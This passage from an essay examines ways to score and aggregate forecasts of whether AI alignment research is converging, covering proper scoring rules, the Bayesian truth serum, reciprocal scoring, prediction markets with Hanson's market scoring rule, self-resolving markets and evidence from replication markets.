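| Forecast | Brier penalty if it doesn't happen | Brier penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't happen | Log penalty if it happens |
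|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

The Brier and log scores differ most when something happens that forecasters had almost ruled out. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier penalties are similar, at 0.95 and 0.84. Their log penalties are further apart, at 3.77 and 2.45, because the experts had given the outcome almost four times as much probability. The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that happens, so organisers may prefer the Brier score for a panel new to forecasting.

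LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said less than 30%, and another quarter said more than 81%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the problems, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The median forecast therefore gets a squared-error penalty of 0.16, while each forecast in the lowest quarter gets more than 0.49 and each in the highest quarter gets less than 0.04.

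The Brier score also shows why combining forecasts helps. If three people say 10%, 30% and 80%, and the event doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, an average of about 0.25. The average forecast, 40%, has a penalty of 0.16. The difference equals the variance of the three forecasts, so averaging helps most when people disagree, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

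A proper scoring rule rewards honest reports, but a prize for the best score can remove that incentive. Suppose ten panellists all have a credence of 40%, and only the one with the best score wins the prize. If nine of them report 40%, the tenth can report 39% and win outright if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 60% chance. If she also reported 40%, she would have a one-in-ten chance of winning the tie-break. Paying each panellist according to their own score is safer.

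### Why one forecast says little

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. A single outcome can't test this, because an event with a 40% chance fails to happen 60% of the time, only slightly more often than an event with a 50% chance.

Even 20 forecasts are too few to measure calibration precisely. If a perfectly calibrated person makes 20 independent forecasts of 40%, we would expect eight to come true, but anything from four to twelve (20% to 60%) would be unremarkable. Questions about convergence take years to settle and often depend on the same events, so nobody is likely to build up a long record of independent forecasts on them.

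Researchers could instead be judged on questions that resolve sooner, such as questions about next year's conference papers. But the 2022 tournament found no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term risks, so short-term accuracy doesn't yet show which side to trust. A quicker alternative is to compare each person's forecasts with the group's combined forecast. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that scores based on outcomes are noisy because outcomes are partly luck. However, comparing forecasts with the group's would penalise a lone researcher who was right when the rest of the field was wrong.

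### The Bayesian truth serum

Some questions have no outcome to score against. Whether alignment research has a paradigm in 2029 may still be a matter of opinion in 2040. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers to such questions. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The score for someone who chose answer k is

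score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and y_k is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is the information score, which is high for answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term penalises differences between the person's own predictions p_j and the real shares x_j, summed over all possible answers j. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and the organisers choose α > 0 to set its weight.

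For example, if 40% of a panel answer "yes" and every member predicted that 25% would, "yes" has an information score of ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and "no" has a score of ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than the panel predicted.

The method works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the field would honestly say "yes". By Bayes's rule, a researcher who would say "yes" herself gives the higher figure a 75% chance and predicts that 50% will say "yes". A researcher who would say "no" gives it a one-in-three chance and predicts 33%. The first researcher therefore expects the group's average prediction for "yes" to be too low, since it includes predictions from people who don't share her view. If the group is large and everyone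 else is honest, both researchers can expect a higher information score from telling the truth. The first expects 0.11 for "yes" and −0.19 for "no", while the second expects −0.28 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no".

The Bayesian truth serum has some experimental support. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which did not exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. But an online experiment by Burdea suggests that the quality of reported beliefs may depend more on whether people understand the task and make an effort than on whether the method formally rewards honesty. Alignment researchers could probably follow the instructions, but unlike most people in a brand survey, they may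 have professional reasons to mislead.

Several of the method's assumptions could fail in a small field. In a panel of ten, each person's answer changes the share by ten percentage points, so people can affect the result they are trying to predict. The method also requires researchers to start from similar beliefs about the field, and those from different schools may not. Researchers may also know their colleagues' opinions too well. AE Studio's respondents predicted the popularity of each research direction accurately, and when predictions match the real shares, the information score is close to zero for every answer, so honest answers score no better than dishonest ones. Researchers are less sure of their peers' opinions on other subjects. When *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to predict their peers' answers, the middle half of the predictions in one version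 ran from 20% to 60%.

Groups can also cheat by coordinating their answers. Suppose 20 people on a panel of 100 would honestly say "yes" and everyone predicts 20%. If 15 others secretly agree to say "yes" too, the share rises to 35%, and each of them gets an information score of ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, instead of the zero they would get by answering honestly.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divided skilled forecasters into two groups and asked each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earned bigger rewards. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, each person's best strategy is to look for the truth too.

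Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment on questions with observable outcomes. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive to be right. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, which nobody could observe directly. Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking still looks reasonable in hindsight.

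People could also coordinate on a lazy answer. In their example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same number, the others have to do it too to win the prize.

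Private information causes another problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each person on a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, compared with 35% for a team of ten. The independence assumption is doubtful for alignment, where the most useful information may be a company's unpublished plans. If everyone who knows about them works for that company and has to keep them secret, a bigger team won't help.

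Reciprocal scoring is also a poor way to measure whether beliefs are converging, because it rewards people for matching one another's forecasts. Their reported forecasts could move closer together while their real opinions stayed the same. Reciprocal scoring is better suited to predicting outcomes, such as which methods will still work on more capable systems. The Bayesian truth serum is more suitable for measuring researchers' own opinions because it doesn't favour the popular answer.

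### Researchers with a stake in the answer

A researcher may want people to believe that the field is converging on her own agenda, because funders and newcomers tend to go where they think the field is heading. A proper scoring rule penalizes exaggeration, but only slightly. Someone who believes 30% and reports 60% adds 0.3², or 0.09, to her expected Brier penalty. If the panel pays $1,000 for a perfect score and nothing for the worst, she loses $90 on average, while a grant could be worth thousands of times more.

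One remedy is to publish forecasts anonymously, so that nobody can use them to advertise. But colleagues in a small field may recognise who wrote an argument, and anonymous forecasters can't earn a public reputation for accuracy.

Panellists could also declare their research agendas in advance, so that the organisers can compare each group's forecasts about its own work with everyone else's. A gap would not prove dishonesty, since people usually choose an agenda because they expect it to succeed. But if each group's forecasts about its own work turned out too high over many questions, readers would know to discount them.

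A third option is to add forecasters from outside the field, who have less to gain but may also know less. On four AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, while experts assigned 24.6%. Excluding the experts' forecasts as biased would have made the panel less accurate. It is better to report insiders' and outsiders' forecasts separately.

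### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even an honest forecast of convergence can help cause it. Wentworth gave his 40% forecast in his 2022 update to *The Plan*. In a comment on that post, he wrote that large organisations mostly drift with the ideas around them. If the field converged on decoding neural networks, he expected the major AI companies to follow. He thought he had a "nonzero ability to steer" this drift, for instance by making it publicly known that useful lines of alignment research were converging. A forecast can also make convergence less likely. If a panel predicted that nearly everyone would soon work on interpretability, a funder who values variety might pay people to work on something else.

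This breaks the usual argument for proper scoring rules, which assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose the field has a 20% chance of converging if the forecast is 0%, and each extra percentage point in the published forecast adds half a point to that chance:

chance of convergence = 0.2 + 0.5p

Suppose a forecast of p makes the probability of convergence 0.2 + 0.5p. The only forecast that equals the probability it produces is 40%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. A forecaster who says 0% lowers the probability to 20%, and her expected penalty is only 0.20. She gets a better score for a forecast she knows is wrong, because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

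A large panel reduces this temptation because one person can hardly move the median of 200 answers, though a coordinated group still could. The organisers could also seal the forecasts until the question is settled. This would prevent the forecasts from influencing the result, but nobody could use them to decide what to fund or study.

Each panellist could give two forecasts, one assuming the results are published and one assuming they stay sealed. The organisers would then toss a coin to decide whether to publish, and score only the forecast that applied. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much the panellists think publication influences the outcome. It would not show whether they are right, because the organisers would see what happens under only one of the two conditions.

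A similar difficulty arises when organisers ask how much a funder's decision would matter. They might ask for the probability of convergence on interpretability if a major funder backs it and if the funder doesn't. But the funder may back interpretability because the field is already moving that way, so the difference between the answers isn't the effect of the money. Karger and colleagues address this by telling forecasters to assume that the decision takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same for the moment. That makes the question clearer, but nobody will observe both outcomes, so organisers would have to score the answers by a method such as reciprocal scoring.

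## What would a prediction market add?

A prediction market would add a joint forecast that can change between surveys of researchers. People bet whenever they think the current odds are wrong, and the latest price serves as the forecast.

A prediction market could trade on whether the effective number of topics in safety papers will be at least a quarter lower in 2028 than in 2025. A "yes" share pays $1 if it is, and a "no" share pays $1 if it isn't. Exactly one of the two will pay, so a bank can sell the pair for $1 without risk, and the buyer can keep one share and sell the other.

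Suppose "yes" shares cost 40 cents. Someone who gives the event a 60% chance expects each share to be worth 60 cents, so she buys some, which pushes the price up. Someone who gives it a 20% chance buys "no" shares, which pushes the price of "yes" down. When nobody wants to trade any more, people can read the price as a probability. A person who bets $1,000 moves the price further than one who bets $10, and cautious people bet less, so the price isn't the average of the traders' credences.

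### Hanson's case for betting on science

Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) argues that universities reward researchers for being popular with other insiders rather than for being right. Hanson proposed betting markets on disputed scientific questions. Researchers would back their claims with at least small bets, journalists would report the market price as the current consensus, and funders would subsidise markets on the questions they cared about.

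One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who could have opened a market on continental drift for a panel of geologists to judge a century later. Offering to bet at odds of one to four would have meant claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who called drift impossible would have had to accept that figure or risk money to lower it. Wegener died in 1930, but his children could have sold his shares at a profit once opinion changed. The example is appealing because Wegener was right, but believers in an expanding earth could have opened a similar market and left their children worthless shares.

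In another of Hanson's stories, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle. Traders give a 4% chance that the mass is above a certain value. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on a measurement that cuts the chance to at most 0.1%. The laboratory buys "no" shares before it publishes, sells them as other people accept the result, and makes $400,000. The foundation has paid for an answer without choosing who should look for it, and a funder of alignment research could likewise pay for evidence on a question without choosing between agendas.

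Hanson assumed that opinion on most scientific questions eventually converges, so bets on them can be settled. He admitted that this might be wrong and suggested checking what happened to a random sample of questions from several centuries ago, which would avoid the bias in histories of famous successes. It is unclear whether alignment researchers will eventually agree, so a market on alignment needs narrower questions with deadlines.

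### The logarithmic market scoring rule

In a small market, someone who wants to bet may find nobody to bet against. The solution in Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) is an automatic market maker, a program that always offers to trade. It sets prices with a cost function,

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares it has sold, and the sponsor chooses b. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of the next small fraction of a "yes" share is

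price of "yes" = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 50%, and C is 100 ln 2, or about 69.3. A trader whose credence is 40% buys "no" shares until the price of "yes" falls to 40%. This happens when e^(n/100) is 1.5, so she buys about 40.5 shares. C is now 100 ln 2.5, or about 91.6, so she has paid about $22.3. If the answer is no, her shares pay $40.5 and she gains $18.2. If it is yes, she loses the $22.3.

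She has no reason to buy more, because the next "no" share would cost slightly over 60 cents and she thinks it is worth exactly 60. The rule rewards honest forecasts in the same way as the logarithmic score. Her gain or loss is 100 times the difference between the log scores of her forecast and the previous one:

100 ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 18.2 if the answer is no

100 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ −22.3 if the answer is yes

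A second trader then raises the price from 40% to 70% by buying 125.3 "yes" shares for $69.3. If the answer is yes, the sponsor pays him $125.3 after collecting $91.6 from the two traders, and so loses about $33.7. It would have lost the same amount to one person who moved the price straight from 50% to 70%. The sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade in between. The sponsor loses the most, 100 ln 2 or about $69.3, when the final price for the correct answer is close to 100%.

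With b at 1,000, every amount would be ten times larger. The sponsor could lose up to $693, but traders could win more, and anyone trying to manipulate the price would have to risk more.

One logarithmic market could also cover all 16 combinations of answers to the four convergence questions (on topics, methods, beliefs and company plans). With b at 100 and even starting odds, the sponsor could lose at most 100 ln 16, or $277, the same as for four separate markets. A trader could bet that methods will converge if topics do, without changing the price on topics. The prices would show how strongly traders expect the answers to be correlated, which matters to anyone combining them into one verdict.

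### Have markets done better than surveys?

Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that the only real way to test a hypothesis is to do an experiment. Few traders will have done one, so most can contribute only opinions. Researchers have tested whether such opinions are useful by betting on replications, in which a new team repeats a published study to see whether the result holds up.

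Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate. Each participant got $100 to trade with, and between 18 and 40 people traded on each study. Replication teams had finished 41 of the replications, and 16 had succeeded. Counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. The same people had estimated the probabilities in a survey before trading. Their average estimate was right about 23 of 40 studies, or 58%, which could easily be luck. Giving more weight to people who said they knew the subject well lowered the survey's accuracy to 50%.

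Prediction markets and surveys did equally well in two tests of forecasting whether findings would replicate. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments, and 13 replicated. The markets were right about 18 of the 21, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). The survey was also right about 18, according to *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which pools four such projects. Markets and surveys tied again in the newest test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026).

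| Project | Findings with both forecasts | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2, psychology | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Nature and Science (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Social psychology and decision making (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 28 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 131 | 93 | 86 |

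Across the first four projects, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a gap that chance could explain. The markets' prices were slightly closer to the outcome (counted as 0 or 1) than the surveys' forecasts, with an average error of 0.38 compared with 0.42, and this difference is unlikely to be luck. Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that such a gain justifies the extra cost of a market.

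People always answered the survey before trading, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. They had already thought about each study once, which may have helped the markets. Knowing they would soon bet on the same studies may also have made them answer the survey more carefully.

Both methods were too optimistic. In the pooled data, the average market price was 63%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. If alignment researchers are similarly optimistic about their own field, betting won't necessarily correct their optimism.

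Looking up a study's p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if there were no real effect, predicted replication about as well as prediction markets did. Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) criticizes markets for being slow by comparison. Gordon and colleagues found that results with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28%. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right 72% to 74% of the time.

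Replications are also unusually easy to bet on, because a statistical test settles each bet soon after the experiment ends. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* points out that scientists usually reach a consensus gradually rather than through a single event.

### Yudkowsky's question on Manifold

Manifold is a website where people post questions and bet on them with play money called mana. Play-money markets have still done well at forecasting film revenues and scientific progress, according to Hanson's 2007 paper. One Manifold question, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern...?* To count, the pattern must be inside a large language model, and its meaning must be of a kind that was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. In early May 2026, the price of "yes" was 26%, and 789 people had traded a total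 of about 400,000 mana.

To count under Yudkowsky's question, a discovery would have to help explain something that only newer systems can do, such as talk like a person. He explains the question mostly through examples that would not count. In one, researchers found where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France and changed it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. He excludes this because early AI programs could store such facts too. He also excludes a map of places inside a model, since video games used coordinates long before 2006, and any statistical method that was already known.

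The question will be settled by Yudkowsky's personal judgment, and he can't fairly answer no before the end of December 2026. The price therefore combines two probabilities. Suppose traders think there is a 65% chance that researchers will publish something most interpretability specialists would accept, and a 40% chance that Yudkowsky would then accept it too. The price should be

0.65 × 0.40 = 26%

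With a judge who would accept it nine times out of ten, the same expectations about research would give a price of about 59%.

The judgment could be hard. A supporter could call Goodfire's surface, which arranges words by how closely they rhyme, a new kind of representation, but a sceptic could reply that researchers were placing similar words near one another in mathematical spaces well before 2006.

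Yudkowsky is a natural judge of what he meant, and his long list of exclusions helps traders predict his decision. But he also wrote that he intended the question to assert that nobody would manage this by the deadline, so he would be ruling on his own prediction. Even an honest judge in that position may set a high bar.

Other people on Manifold have tried to limit such conflicts. The creator of *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* kept the final decision but promised not to trade. *Details of SSI's research and technology will leak* was based on a Forbes writer's prediction, and its creator felt free to bet because he had agreed to accept the writer's verdict even if he disagreed with it. That removes the creator's conflict of interest, but the writer is still judging his own forecast.

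Hanson's remedy was to let traders choose among judges. If the same claim traded at 26% with Yudkowsky as judge and 59% with a panel of interpretability researchers, the gap would show how much traders thought the choice of judge mattered. Even then, the question would be about a discovery, which researchers could make without agreeing on what to do next.

### Problems for a convergence market

The number of traders may be the least serious problem. The replication markets worked with a few dozen people each, and an automatic market maker can trade with just one. But small markets are easy to distort. With b at 100, someone who wanted the field to look united could push the price from 50% to 80% by risking about $92. Hanson argues that other people profit by correcting the price. A trader who still believed 50% could move it back and expect to gain about $22. A busy researcher may not bother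 for $22, so the sponsor has to consider this incentive when choosing b.

Questions that take years to resolve also tie up traders' money. Suppose a share that pays $1 in three years costs 55 cents, and a trader thinks it has a 60% chance of paying. Her expected return is about 9%. A savings account at 4% a year would give her more than 12%, so she doesn't buy, even though she thinks the price is too low. Only 22 traders had traded on Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"...?*, which is about whether a leading model will reason in something other than human language by the end of 2030.

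Hanson suggested that the bank invest the stakes, so that a winning share would pay $1 plus any investment earnings. Traders could also sell before the deadline, as people in their fifties do with forty-year bonds. He conceded that long-running questions would still be less attractive, and that someone might keep a price at the wrong level, hoping others would give up first. Organisers can avoid part of the problem by supplying the stakes, as Dreber and colleagues did, but a possible payment in 2029 gives traders little reason to think hard in 2027.

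The market does not need to stay open all that time. In the replication markets, about 65% of the improvement in accuracy came within the first hour of trading, and 90% within a week. Two weeks of trading each year might therefore capture most of what researchers know.

Traders who can influence the outcome are a bigger problem. Hanson worried less about this for basic science because "nature has no insiders or employees", but alignment research has many of both. Someone who helps to write a company's safety plan could bet on what it will say, and members of a survey panel could bet on their own answers. Dreber and colleagues barred people from betting on replications they were carrying out. Organisers could bar company staff from the question about plans and panellists from the question about beliefs, but they would lose some of the best-informed traders. Low limits on stakes would also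 help, though they wouldn't stop a published price from influencing funders, as any published forecast can.

Disputes over settlement will remain even with a careful resolution rule. Hanson would let judges give partial verdicts, such as 70% yes, or choose a separate answer meaning "too vague to judge". Thorough judging can also cost more than a small market contains, so he proposed a lottery. Suppose a market holds $1,000, traders accept a judging fee of 10%, and the judges charge $5,000. The organisers gamble the $1,000 on a one-in-fifty chance of $50,000. If they win, a tenth of the money pays the judges. If they lose, all the shares become worthless and no judging is needed. The expected payout before fees is unchanged, but few researchers would like this arrangement. Dreber and colleagues suggested a gentler approach, running markets on many studies and then replicating a random selection.

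### Markets that settle without a verdict

If a question may never have an agreed answer, organisers could pay traders according to the final price, but then a share would be worth whatever the last traders said it was. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this a bubble without a fundamental value. It describes a replication market that researchers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes, but the participants had expected real results to decide their bets, so its success doesn't show that people would be as careful without that expectation.

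Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version with better incentives:

1. Forecasters report one at a time, and each sees all the earlier reports.
2. After every report, there is a fixed chance that the market ends.
3. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else earns more the closer they moved the forecast to the final one.

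If the previous forecast was q, a forecaster reports p and the final forecast is r, her payment can be written as

b × [r ln(p/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

With b at 100, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 40% earns $6.1 if the final forecast is 30% and loses $2.0 if it is 50%.

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's reports, so her forecast can be used in place of the truth. An early forecaster might try to mislead her, but other people's information will probably outweigh one false report by the time the market ends. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too few reports follow theirs to outweigh a false one. If everyone repeats the starting forecast, they all earn nothing.

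Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large pool of rational forecasters who start from the same beliefs and whose information is independent conditional on the true answer. But alignment researchers read many of the same papers, and theorists and experimenters start from very different beliefs. If the whole group shares a mistake, the final forecaster will probably share it too. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness. The design might produce a useful summary of informed opinion on whether the field has a paradigm, but it can't check whether that opinion is right.

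### When is a market worth running?

Even a perfect market could not replace a survey of beliefs, because a price, like an average, can hide disagreement. An essay also called *Prediction Markets for Science* argues that public prices would help communicate scientific consensus, or the lack of it. Prices could communicate the odds of an event, but a journalist would still need a survey to find out whether researchers agreed.

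A market is most useful when a question has a clear answer within a year or so, when different people know different relevant things, and when somebody needs an updated forecast between surveys. Yearly versions of the questions about topics and methods meet the first condition. One example is whether interpretability's share of safety papers at the ten conferences will rise next year. Conference reviewers, company researchers and people who run training programmes may each know something about the answer. The questions about beliefs and company plans are poor subjects for a market because of insiders.

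The subsidy is affordable. With b at 1,000, ten yes-or-no questions that start at 50% would cost a sponsor at most $6,931, not counting staff time and software. Organisers could ask a random half of the participants to answer the survey before trading and the other half to trade first, a test that Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend. They could then compare the market's prices with the survey's median and with a straight line extended from earlier years. If the prices weren't more accurate than both after two or three years, the organisers could close the market and spend the money on keeping more people in the survey.
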